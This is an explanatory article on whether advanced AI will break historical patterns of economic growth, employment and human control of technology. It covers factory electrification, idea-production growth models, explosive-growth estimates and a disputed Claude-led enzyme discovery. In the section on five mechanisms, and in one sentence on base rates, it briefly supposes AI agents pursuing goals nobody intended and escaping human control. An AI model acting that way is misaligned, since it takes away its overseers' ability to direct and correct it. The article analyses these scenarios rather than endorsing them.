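# Claimed mechanisms by which advanced AI breaks historical technology patterns

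## What past technologies suggest about AI, and what would break the pattern

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that can do much or all of the intellectual work people now do, often start from the history of earlier technologies. Electric motors, cars and computers changed how people worked and lived, but in the United States these changes took decades, and they neither raised the long-run rate of economic growth nor left most people jobless. Someone who expects AI to follow the same course is using a *base rate* as a starting estimate. A base rate is how often something happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the *reference class*. Others accept this history but deny that it applies to AI, because they think AI has, or will have, some property that those technologies lacked.

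Forecasters usually pick *general-purpose technologies* as the reference class for AI. These are technologies, such as electricity, that are used across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, quote the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, who say that such technologies open up opportunities rather than supply finished solutions. The electric motor saved some energy, but it mattered because engineers could design better factories around it. Other economists have drawn up criteria (wide scope for improvement, many uses, many products and processes, strong complementarities with other technologies) and a list of cases that runs from the waterwheel to the internet and includes the factory system. David and Wright suspect that the list is too long, since history may not have had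 room for so many separate revolutions. A forecaster who counts how often such technologies changed some outcome therefore has to decide first which ones belong in the count.

Past cases are useful for forecasting only while the conditions that produced their outcomes remain in place. For example, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, several models from the early 1970s extended the trend of the preceding years and greatly overestimated American energy demand in 2000. That trend depended on cheap oil, which gave people little reason to economise, and they did economise after the price shocks later in the decade. More data from the years of cheap oil would not have improved the forecasts, but asking why demand was rising might have.

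### Four regularities in the record

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for some 150 years. Charles Jones's *The Facts of Economic Growth* puts it at around $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014. Over the same period Americans adopted electric power, the internal combustion engine, semiconductors and the internet, and *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) finds no lasting change in the growth rate from any of them. Growth stayed at about 2 per cent even as computing power became 100 million times cheaper. Conversable Economist (2026) remarks that someone who learned in 1970 that this was coming could easily have predicted an unrecognisable economy.

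Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, traces growth to the supply of ideas. An idea, unlike a laptop, can serve any number of people at once, so living standards depend on the total stock of ideas, which depends on how many people are looking for them. The long-run growth rate of income per person therefore depends on how fast the number of people looking for ideas grows. New ideas also get harder to find. On this account, an economy with electricity alone would have run into diminishing returns, and the semiconductor kept growth at 2 per cent when it would otherwise have slowed. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, offer some support by calculating that if machines had taken over no further tasks after 1950, US private-sector productivity would have seen essentially no growth between then and 2023. Their numbers are preliminary, and they estimated the share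 of automated tasks by querying ChatGPT.

Large productivity gains have also tended to come decades after an invention. The standard example is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David used in 1990 to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. Edison's lamp dates from 1879 and his first generating stations from 1881. Yet *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) reports David's figure that electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical drive in factories in 1900. Electricity's share of factory power passed half around 1919 and neared 80 per cent in 1929, according to David and Wright. Manufacturing output relative to inputs of capital and labour had grown less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, but it grew more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929, with growth accelerating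 in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

Most of the delay came from the buildings around the motors. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one engine, through long shafts and leather belts. *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* describes three stages of electrification. Owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. Then they split the machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and a smaller motor. Finally they gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts. This last step let them arrange machines in the order in which materials moved, on one floor, in a lighter building, and stop one department without stopping the rest. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, cites an estimate that energy made up just 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs. Handling materials, by contrast,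 took over a fifth of the average factory's wage bill. The big savings therefore came from changing the layout, which often required a new plant.

Owners had good reason to keep an old plant that still worked. Damron collected factory-level reports from North Carolina, where 5 per cent of cotton mills used electricity in 1905 and 83 per cent in 1926. Factories that ran on water power converted less readily than those that ran on steam. Partnerships and sole owners converted less readily than corporations, probably because they had more trouble raising the money. A hydroelectric plant encouraged conversion only within about 30 kilometres. Electrification accounts for only part of the productivity surge of the 1920s, between a quarter and a half in the growth-accounting studies that Damron surveys. David and Wright credit the surge to the new factories together with a new labour market, in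 which mass immigration from Europe had ended after 1914 and real industrial wages rose by 50 to 70 per cent in a decade.

The third regularity is that employment recovered after each wave of automation. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of threshing, lift operation and most typing, which machines took over while the workforce as a whole moved into other jobs. Particular people could still lose out. In the factories Damron studied, electrification raised average wages, but the best-paid workers gained most and labour's share of output fell. Forecasts that the pattern would end have mostly been wrong so far. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists; ten years on, as Jones points out, there are more radiologists and they earn more. Radiologists do other things besides reading scans, and automating part of a job can make the remaining part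 more valuable, but this does not help workers if machines can do all of their tasks.

The last regularity, a qualitative one, is that people decided what machines were for. Boilers exploded and cars killed pedestrians, but no machine chose its own purpose. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this to continue. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, though their view has critics. The pattern has had no exceptions, but it is weaker evidence than that suggests, because no steam engine or dynamo could pursue an aim over many steps on its own. History therefore contains no test of whether people can stay in charge of a machine that does.

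### Five mechanisms and four questions

People who expect AI to break the historical pattern point to five features, some partly present already and some only expected. AI workers could be copied at will and run much faster than people. Jones sketches billions of virtual research assistants working a hundred times as fast as humans. AI could automate invention, so that the flow of new ideas would no longer depend on how many people were looking for them. AI systems could also do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which would then do more of that research, a process researchers call *recursive self-improvement*. AI and robots together could perform every task a human can, more cheaply, leaving displaced workers no other jobs to move into. Finally, an AI *agent*, a system that chooses and carries out steps towards an outcome without instructions for each step, might pursue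 goals that nobody intended.

| Proposed mechanism | Regularity it would break | Cause it would remove |
|---|---|---|
| Workers that can be copied and run fast | Growth near 2 per cent; decades of delay | The supply of skilled workers grows slowly |
| Automated invention | Growth near 2 per cent | New ideas come from people |
| AI that improves AI | Growth near 2 per cent; decades of delay | Human researchers set the pace of improvement |
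| Full replacement of human labour | Employment recovers | Some tasks always remain for people |
| A technology that sets its own goals | People decide what machines are for | Machines have no aims of their own |

Jones, who has spent a career on the 2 per cent line and admits to a bias in its favour, still expects AI to change things profoundly within about 25 years. Whether that expectation is reasonable, for any one of the mechanisms, turns on four questions:

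1. Which past regularity would the mechanism break?
2. What produced that regularity?
3. Does AI remove that cause?
4. How large would the change be, and how soon would it come?

### Trying the questions on nuclear power and the Industrial Revolution

Nuclear power was new by any standard, since a reactor draws an enormous amount of energy from very little fuel. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". (Defenders later maintained that Strauss meant fusion. Thomas Wellock, historian at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, rejects this in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*, having found nothing in Strauss's papers to support it.)

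Strauss expected households to stop paying for electricity by the amount they used. They paid this way because power was costly to supply, and fuel was a small part of that cost. The president of one utility, Cleveland Electric Illuminating, said so at the time and called the forecast a myth. Even free fuel would have left most of the bill, so nuclear power, though new, did not remove the main reason households paid by use.

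Later forecasters had more data but also misjudged the scale and timing of change. The US Energy Information Administration expected 1,200 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity by 2000, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences gives the actual figure as 98. Almost 700 of those gigawatts were expected during the 1990s, when capacity declined slightly. According to Krymm's *A New Look at Nuclear Power Costs*, forecasts from mid-1973 had nuclear power supplying perhaps a third of the world's energy by the end of the century. Those forecasts assumed oil at $2 to $3 a barrel. Within a year it cost $8 to $12, which on its face should have helped nuclear power.

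To show that the base rate for an outcome is misleading for a new technology, one has to argue that a new feature of the technology removes whatever produced that outcome before. It isn't enough to show that the technology is unprecedented in some respect, because nearly every general-purpose technology is. Strauss could have shown this about nuclear power without showing that the base rate was misleading. The argument also has to be made separately for each outcome. AI workers that can be copied might end the pattern of 2 per cent growth while people stay firmly in charge, and an AI system might escape human control while the economy grows at its usual rate.

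Economists sometimes still dispute the size of a technology's effect long after the event. In work summarised by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, economists estimate that US output in 1890 would have been 25 per cent lower without railways. Earlier estimates of the loss were 2.7 and 3.2 per cent. At 2 per cent annual growth, an economy would take between fourteen and fifteen years to make up the largest of these losses, and less than two years to make up either of the others. All these estimates compare levels of output, and even a gain as large as the railways may have brought need not mean a lasting change in the growth rate.

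There has been one lasting change, an acceleration in the growth of world output per person. DeLong's *The Reality of Economic Growth* puts that growth at perhaps 0.15 per cent a year between 1500 and 1800, roughly 1 per cent in the nineteenth century and about 2 per cent in the twentieth. Output per person would take about 460 years to double at the first rate and 35 at the last. A forecaster in 1800 who extended the trend of the previous three centuries would have expected it to rise from $250 to about $290 by 1900, but it reached $850.

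The pattern that broke was near-stagnation in living standards. The usual explanation, which goes back to Thomas Malthus, is that when output rose, population rose too and absorbed much of the gain. DeLong's figures fit this, with population growing by 0.2 per cent a year between 1500 and 1800, faster than output per person, so that more than half of all growth in output went to supporting additional people. During industrialisation, population growth tripled to 0.6 per cent a year in the nineteenth century, but output grew faster than population could follow. The break was still slow by the standards of current AI forecasts, with growth averaging only 1 per cent a year over its first century. It also didn't come from a single machine. Historians whom Damron cites found that steam power spread slowly through American manufacturing, and that factories with steam engines owed most of their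 advantage to their size and finer division of labour.

The base rate for a technology raising long-run growth depends on the period and region counted. No general-purpose technology has raised the long-run American growth rate since 1870, so a reference class that starts there gives a base rate of zero. A reference class that covers the whole world since 1500 includes a more than tenfold rise in growth, spread over two centuries. Deciding which class AI belongs to requires knowing what has held growth near 2 per cent and whether AI would remove that constraint, which counting cases cannot show.

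## Workers that can be copied and run fast

In Jones's account, long-run growth depends on how fast the number of people looking for ideas rises. None of the technologies that Americans adopted after 1870 could add to that number. Electric motors and computers helped existing workers. An AI system that could do a whole job would amount to an extra worker, and employers could have as many as they would buy chips and electricity for. People who expect this to speed up growth point to three separate properties of AI.

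Training a large AI system is expensive, but each additional copy costs only the hardware that runs it. Every new surgeon, by contrast, takes about thirty years to raise and train. Erdil and Besiroglu note in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) that an employer can also copy the best system available, while anyone hiring people has to accept a wide spread of ability and diligence.

An AI system may also do an hour of human thinking in a few minutes. Adding copies can't replace this speed when each step of a task depends on the result of the step before. A thousand copies would finish such a task no sooner than one, but a system that runs ten times as fast would finish in a tenth of the time. The advantage disappears when the work has to wait for something outside the computer, such as the growth of a bacterial culture.

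All copies of a system also share whatever its developer trains into it, whereas every child has to learn arithmetic anew. This advantage is limited in current systems because a copy mostly loses what it learns during a job when the job ends, unless it leaves notes for other copies or the developer uses the record for further training.

Copying alone would make the supply of labour independent of the size of the human population. The number of people who can start work this year depends on births two decades ago, while the number of AI workers would depend on how many chips companies had bought. Speed and shared learning would make each copy more valuable.

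### The 950-agent enzyme search

A biology project at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, suggests what copied workers can already do and how hard that is to measure. In 2026 the company set up a molecular biology group with its own laboratory. The group searched for new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why they used AI agents in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Ordinary search programs sort proteins by features that someone has chosen in advance. Human experts can notice oddities outside those features, but they can't keep up with databases that double in size every four years.

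*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which a team gave Claude one brief and a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks along the way. They gathered about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read. The find that Anthropic announced on 23 September came from a side investigation. An agent reading the raw DNA of a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye" next to the gene for an unusual enzyme. It then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind the gene-editing tool.

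Anthropic's round figures of 950 agents and 21 hours multiply to 19,950 agent-hours. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need about ten years to work that many hours.

Ten years is an upper limit, however. Constantin's exact figures are 949 sessions, 21.5 hours and 215.6 million tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes). If every session had run the whole time, each would have processed only about three tokens a second, which is slow for a model of this kind. Many sessions were probably short or spent much of their time waiting for programs to finish.

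An agent-hour is also not equivalent to an hour of skilled human work. Someone who studies an enzyme family for ten years knows far more in the tenth year than in the first. The 949 sessions all began with the same trained model, none lasted longer than a day, and the agents could pass on only what they wrote down. Much of the work was scoring thousands of candidates, many of which an experienced biologist might have dismissed at a glance. But an agent can read a paper or write a program far faster than a person, so for some tasks an agent-hour is worth many human hours. The total number of agent-hours Anthropic ran is therefore a poor guide to how much research the agents produced.

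Some biologists think the hard part is still to come. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, cites a widely shared post in which one of them wrote that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often easy, and that the real discovery lies in working out what the system does. Nobody yet knows what this one does, and Anthropic's scientists, who did all the laboratory work, have not shown that the enzyme is active. Anthropic writes in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude made the find "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) adds that the search ran without human intervention, but that in the later analysis, according to the company's technical report, the scientists gave directions and Claude wrote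 and ran the code.

Another team may also have found the system first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than one, but had not published. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the New York Times, "Many of us know about these systems." The Irish Times (2026) reports in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that Mestre's team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models, in which case every copy would have had it. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, that its biologists could not see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. *Anthropic's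 announcement of a 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy. Here's why* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. No public evidence settles the question.

If Mestre is right about the guidance, people supplied some of the skill in those ten working years. The dispute over who first noticed the repeats matters less here, because either way Anthropic could set hundreds of copies of one trained system to work on a database for a day, which no university department can do with biologists.

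### Why extra workers could speed up growth

The economic argument depends on what output can buy. An *accumulable input* is an input to production that people can increase by spending output on it. Machines are accumulable, because a factory can sell its goods and order more machines. Human workers largely aren't, since no amount of spending makes more adults appear next year. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

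1. Output depends on labour, capital (machines and buildings) and ideas.
2. Doubling labour and capital would double output, because one could build and staff a second copy of every factory. The new factories could simply use the old designs.
3. Doubling the stock of ideas as well would make every factory more productive, so output would more than double. Economists call this *increasing returns to scale*.
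4. If output can buy more of all three inputs, each round of growth pays for a larger one, and growth speeds up.
5. Before about 1880 it could. More output fed more people, who had more ideas.
6. Then, in what historians call the demographic transition, families in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. Extra output now made people richer and better educated, without making them more numerous, and growth soon stopped accelerating.
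7. AI systems that could replace people in both production and research would let output buy labour again.

Ideas get harder to find, which works against step 4. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as $Y = AK^{\beta}$. Here $K$ stands for machines and AI workers together, $A$ is productivity, which comes from ideas, and $\beta$ is an *elasticity*: the percentage by which output rises when $K$ rises by 1 per cent. Productivity grows according to

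$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{-\phi} I^{\lambda}$$

where $I$ is the amount spent on research, $\phi$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and $\lambda$ measures how much extra research adds. Growth accelerates if $\beta + \lambda/\phi$ is greater than 1. For the American economy, a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues puts $\lambda/\phi$ at about 0.32, so that doubling research eventually raises productivity by about 25 per cent. It follows that $\beta$ only has to exceed 0.68. If a second copy of every factory really doubles output, $\beta$ is 1.

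The table compares two imaginary economies. Each invests a fixed share of its output, which at first increases its stock of whatever it buys by 10 per cent a year. In the first economy, investment buys both AI workers and machines, and each doubling of the two brings the 25 per cent gain in productivity. In the second, investment buys only machines, the numbers of workers and ideas stay fixed, and each 1 per cent increase in machines raises output by 0.3 per cent.

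| Amount of purchased inputs | Output with AI workers | Yearly growth in inputs | Output with machines only | Yearly growth in machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 100 | 10% |
| 2 | 250 | 12.5% | 123 | 6.2% |
| 4 | 623 | 15.6% | 152 | 3.8% |
| 8 | 1,556 | 19.5% | 187 | 2.3% |

The economy with AI workers reaches the last row after about 15 years, and the one without them after about 47. Real economies haven't stalled like the one without AI workers, because their populations grew and their researchers kept finding ideas. At about 15 years, output in the economy with AI workers is growing by about 26 per cent a year. That is close to *explosive growth*, which means world output growing about ten times as fast as now, or roughly 30 per cent a year. At that rate, output doubles every two years and eight months.

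The timing depends heavily on the assumed starting growth rate. If inputs grew by 2 per cent a year at first, the same three doublings would take about 76 years. Increasing returns make growth speed up, but not necessarily soon.

### Looking back 150 years or 10,000

The demographic transition helps to explain why forecasters can get different base rates from history. The steady 2 per cent growth rate covers only the past 150 years. Over the past 10,000 years, the growth rate of world output has risen. In Davidson's figures, it took thousands of years to go from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent a year, and only a few hundred to go from 0.3 to 3. Extending that pattern would give 30 per cent within decades. Davidson's colleague David Roodman built a model of this kind, and its median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80 per cent range from 2034 to 2065.

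Davidson does not trust such dates, because the models behind them assume that more output still leads to more people. The models also predict faster growth since 1900 than occurred, as one would expect if population had been driving the acceleration and then stopped responding to output. On this reading the two records are consistent, because more output slowly led to more workers for most of the 10,000 years before the last 150, and then stopped doing so. AI that replaced workers would restore the older condition, since output could be used to make more chips and so add to the workforce.

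In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer offered some evidence that larger populations historically advanced technology faster. He compared five regions that had long been isolated from one another and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. Five regions can be ranked in 120 orders, so a perfect match by luck is unlikely. Still, five regions is a small sample, and those with more people may also have had more land or better crops.

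The figures for ancient output are also very uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu cite work by Ben Garfinkel and others on whether the data are reliable and whether a gradual acceleration fits them. Most research on very long-run growth, however, describes a single structural change around the Industrial Revolution. Roodman's own model partly supports that view, because growth around that time was faster than the model can easily explain. If there was only one jump, history gives much less reason to expect another. Davidson concludes that increasing returns probably played an important part but were not the only cause.

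Steady 2 per cent growth is not a safe default either. Davidson found that most theories produce constant growth only if some quantity takes exactly the right value. In the theory Davidson finds most convincing, constant growth requires population to keep growing at a constant rate. The United Nations expects population growth to slow, so without AI, economic growth should slow too. Davidson therefore regards both stagnation and explosive growth as plausible this century. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson tentatively puts the probability of explosive growth at 30 per cent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Economists have been more sceptical. In a survey on growth up to 2100, every expert thought it 90 per cent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 per cent a year on average, although the survey did not prompt them to consider advanced AI.

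### What an AI worker would cost

How soon growth would speed up depends largely on the price of a copy. The economist Robin Hanson modelled this in 2001, in work that Erdil and Besiroglu summarise. In his model, machines are at first so expensive that they do only the tasks where their advantage over people is greatest. As computing gets cheaper, they take over most jobs, and the workforce can then grow as fast as computing capacity. Output grows by 4.3 per cent a year before the change and by about 40 per cent after it.

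Erdil and Besiroglu get a similar result without assuming new ideas or falling prices. In their model, people save a share $s$ of output and spend it on AI workers and machines. Output then grows by at least 30 per cent a year if an AI worker costs no more than $s^{10/7}$ times $150,000. Their best guess is that the human brain performs the equivalent of $10^{15}$ calculations a second, so they estimate that an AI worker running on 2023 chips would cost about $15,000. Reaching 30 per cent growth at that price would require people to save a fifth of output, as Western countries have done in the past.

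The result depends heavily on the guess about the brain. If the true figure is ten times higher, a worker costs $150,000, and the equations give growth of about 6 per cent at the same saving rate. The calculation also ignores the wear on chips. Allowing for it could double the required saving to two-fifths of output, a rate that East Asian countries have reached. Robots would add to the cost, and so would rising chip prices as demand grew. But the price of computing has been halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate computing would be ten times cheaper in a little over eight years.

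Growth that comes only from extra workers faces a further difficulty. If the human population doubled, output might double without anyone becoming richer. AI workers, by contrast, would leave their output for people to consume, but people may not want ten times more of the same goods and services. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth is significantly harder to reach if AI does not also speed up research.

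They also consider a one-time jump in output. If AI took over 90 per cent of tasks and supplied almost unlimited labour for them, output could rise a hundredfold under middling assumptions about how much the remaining tasks limit it. Growth would be explosive if this happened within a decade or so. They regard this as the weakest of their three arguments, partly because nobody knows what share of tasks would remain unautomated.

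### Objections

Erdil and Besiroglu also assess nine reasons explosive growth might not happen even if AI could do most or all human work.

| Objection | Main reply | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | The incentives to use it are very strong; England's bans on exporting industrial machinery failed | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital will run short | Output could grow about a hundredfold first | Unlikely |
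| Automation will be too gradual | Even a slow transition would probably take only 30 to 40 years | Unlikely |
| AI will be too hard to control for wide use | People would probably have to keep too few tasks for this to matter | Unlikely |
| Statistics will miss the growth | Output figures have shown no consistent bias | Unlikely |
| Research will prove harder than expected | Cheap AI workers raise output even without new ideas | Very unlikely |
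| People will prefer human-made goods | The preference covers too small a share of spending | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None of them made labour accumulable | Very unlikely |
| Physics limits production | The economy is nowhere near those limits | Very unlikely |

The verdicts on individual objections look more confident than the overall conclusion, which is that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if such AI arrives. (*Explosive Growth from AI*, Epoch AI's plain-language summary of the paper, gives the odds as "slightly better than even".) The two are compatible because small risks add up. If nine independent objections each had a 7 or 8 per cent chance of preventing explosive growth, together they would bring the odds down to about even. All these probabilities are judgements, since nobody has observed such an economy.

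The reply about earlier technologies needs more defence than it gets, because people could copy software long before they had AI agents, and growth did not speed up. This is probably because a spreadsheet program is useful only when a person is using it, so the number of useful copies depended on the number of people. AI workers escape this limit only to the extent that they can work without supervision. If a person needed one hour to check ten hours of agent work, each person could supervise at most ten hours of it per hour, and output would again depend on the number of people. In the enzyme search, people still had to read the reports and run the experiments.

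Copies also need chips and power. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million workers with the computing needs of a human brain, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force. Companies could still accumulate labour by copying software, which takes moments, but only as fast as chips, data centres and power stations are built to run it.

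A less familiar problem is that copies of the same model make the same mistakes. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of error one time in five. Ten reviewers who err independently would all miss it about once in ten million cases, while ten copies with the same blind spot would all miss it one time in five. The agents that reviewed the enzyme search ran on the same model as the agents whose work they checked. Developers can vary the instructions or mix different models, but it's unclear how much variety this adds. In the growth equations, duplicated effort lowers $\lambda$. The value of 0.32 for $\lambda/\phi$ comes from human researchers, who differ in training and temperament. If it were half as large for copies, growth could still accelerate, but $\beta$ would have to exceed 0.84 instead of 0.68, so a smaller constraint from land or energy could prevent it.

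Land and energy would constrain growth little at first. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that built-up land could expand nearly a hundredfold and energy use about a thousandfold, although the energy figure would require capturing almost all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. At 30 per cent a year, output grows a hundredfold in about 18 years. Resources would therefore limit how long explosive growth lasted more than whether it began, unless another scarce material ran out sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu do not rule out having overlooked one.

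Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate a base rate for bottlenecks in general. Growth has become about thirty times faster since the beginning of farming, and in that time one major bottleneck appeared, when population stopped rising with output. A simple statistical rule gives a 40 per cent chance that another will appear before growth becomes ten times faster than it is now. They settle on a much lower figure because none of the candidates they examined looks restrictive enough to prevent explosive growth. The speed of construction may be the most serious candidate. China has sustained growth of about 10 per cent a year, with a peak of about 15 per cent, while adopting technology from elsewhere. Explosive growth would require the whole world to grow at twice China's peak rate.

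## Automating invention

If the whole world grew faster than China did, it could not adopt technology from elsewhere, as China could. It would have to invent its own, and so far people have done nearly all the inventing. *Automation of invention* means machines doing the work of finding new ideas, in any field from crop breeding to number theory. That work includes choosing a question, thinking of possible answers, testing them and noticing which results matter.

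Automating invention goes further than giving researchers better tools. A statistics program lets an economist complete more analyses in a week, but it produces nothing without the economist. AI that improves AI is automated invention in one field. It attracts the most attention because better AI could speed up research in other fields, but a laboratory could also automate the search for battery materials without improving AI.

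### Why steady growth has needed more and more researchers

Economists summarise research in an *idea production equation*. Erdil and Besiroglu's version has research spending on the right-hand side; the more common one has scientists:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\phi}$$

Here $S$ is research effort, such as the number of scientists, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets how much growth a given effort yields. As before, $A$ is productivity, so the left side is its growth rate, and $\phi$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent $\lambda$ is the elasticity of the growth rate with respect to research effort. If $\lambda$ is 0.8, hiring 1 per cent more scientists raises the growth rate by 0.8 per cent, for example from 2 per cent a year to 2.016 per cent. $\lambda$ is below 1 when additional scientists partly repeat what others are doing. The exponent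 $-\phi$ is the elasticity of the growth rate with respect to productivity, so if $\phi$ is 3, the growth rate falls by about 3 per cent each time productivity rises by 1 per cent.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) explains that, with a fixed number of scientists, growth depends on $\phi$. If $\phi$ is zero, the growth rate stays constant. If $\phi$ is positive, each gain makes the next one harder and growth fades. If $\phi$ is negative, discoveries make later discoveries easier and growth speeds up. Many economic models have assumed that $\phi$ is zero, which would mean that a country could grow at the same rate indefinitely without adding researchers.

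Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this assumption by dividing productivity growth by research effort, a ratio they call research productivity. They estimated effort in the United States by dividing national spending on research, software and creative works by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This gives roughly the number of researchers the money could have hired. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3 per cent a year, while productivity growth fell by somewhat less than half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41.

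These totals could be misleading if research productivity within each industry had stayed constant while the number of industries grew. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at particular products. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, but doubling it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year for seed yields, and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease, measured by the fall in deaths. Research productivity also fell in more than 85 per cent of the firms they studied.

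Part of this result comes from how Bloom and colleagues count ideas. They count going from a thousand transistors to two thousand the same as going from a billion to two billion, because both are doublings. They acknowledge that a more accurate title might have been about whether exponential growth was getting harder to achieve. That is the right question for the 2 per cent line, which is itself exponential.

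Their estimate of 0.32 for $\lambda/\phi$ illustrates how growing research effort can produce only steady growth. In the long run, productivity grows at $\lambda/\phi$ times the growth rate of research effort, so research effort growing at 4.3 per cent a year sustains productivity growth of about 1.4 per cent. Higher productivity also leads to more investment in machines, and if 1 per cent more machines raises output by 0.3 per cent, output per person grows by about 2 per cent a year. This matches the historical figure, but the match is not an independent test because the estimate of 0.32 comes from the same American history. If research effort had stopped growing, growth would have faded quickly. With $\lambda$ equal to 1, each doubling of productivity would have cut the growth rate by a factor of almost nine.

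Research effort could grow for a long time because populations grew and a rising share of workers went into research. At 4.3 per cent a year, effort doubles every sixteen or seventeen years. Human researchers cannot sustain that growth indefinitely, because the share of workers doing research cannot exceed 100 per cent and populations are growing more slowly.

### When machines supply the research effort

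In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones derived conditions under which automation could make growth accelerate, in a paper that Cunningham and colleagues treat as the foundation of this literature. The essential step is to let $S$ stand for machines instead of people. Research effort then becomes an input that can be accumulated. More ideas raise output, some of the extra output funds more research, and that research produces more ideas.

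This loop speeds up growth only if $\beta + \lambda/\phi$ exceeds 1, the same condition as for AI workers in general. Here $\beta$ is the percentage by which output rises when purchased inputs rise by 1 per cent. Suppose machines do all the research but people still staff the factories, shops and hospitals. Output can then buy machines for production but not workers, so $\beta$ is about 0.3. Adding 0.32 for $\lambda/\phi$ gives 0.62. On these figures, growth would still fade, though more slowly than with a fixed number of scientists. Growth would accelerate only if much of production were also automated or if research had much better returns than Bloom and colleagues estimate.

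That calculation assumes that a machine researcher always costs the same. If computing keeps getting cheaper at its recent rate, a fixed budget will buy about 32 per cent more machine research each year. The table shows what different rates of growth in research effort would sustain if $\lambda/\phi$ is 0.32.

| Who does the research | Yearly growth in research effort | Productivity growth this sustains |
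|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | 0% | Fades towards zero |
| People, at the American rate since the 1930s | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| Machines on a fixed budget, with computing getting cheaper at the recent rate | 32% | About 9% |

The last row is a generous illustration. It assumes that machines do every part of research, including the experiments, and that all of it gets cheaper along with computing. If copies of one model repeat each other's work so much that $\lambda/\phi$ is half as large, the 9 per cent falls to 4 or 5. Cheaper computing also depends on research, and the computing industry has needed 18 times as many researchers to keep up its pace. The result in the last row could last only if machines took over that research too.

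Fields form what economists call an *innovation network* when progress in one makes research in another more productive. Better chips run better AI researchers, which may design better chips. These AI researchers may also find materials that make power stations cheaper, which would lower the cost of running the chips. A field with steeply diminishing returns of its own can keep advancing because progress in other fields makes its research more productive.

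In an example with invented numbers, each 1 per cent advance in chips slows further progress in chips by 1 per cent, and the same is true of software. Each 1 per cent advance in one field also makes researchers in the other 0.6 per cent more productive. If the two fields advance together, progress still slows by 0.4 per cent for every 1 per cent they gain. If each joint advance also raises the economy's output, and some of the extra money pays for 0.5 per cent more research, progress speeds up by 0.1 per cent for every 1 per cent gained, although it would still slow with only the help between fields or only the extra money.

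Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, analyse networks like this in general. They find that growth becomes explosive when the technological links between fields and the money from higher output together outweigh diminishing returns. Their benchmark simulation, fitted to trends in AI progress, assumes that software research is fully automated and research in other sectors only 5 per cent automated. It reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that the equations give infinite growth at a definite date. No real economy could grow infinitely fast, so the result is best read as growth that speeds up until something outside the model stops it.

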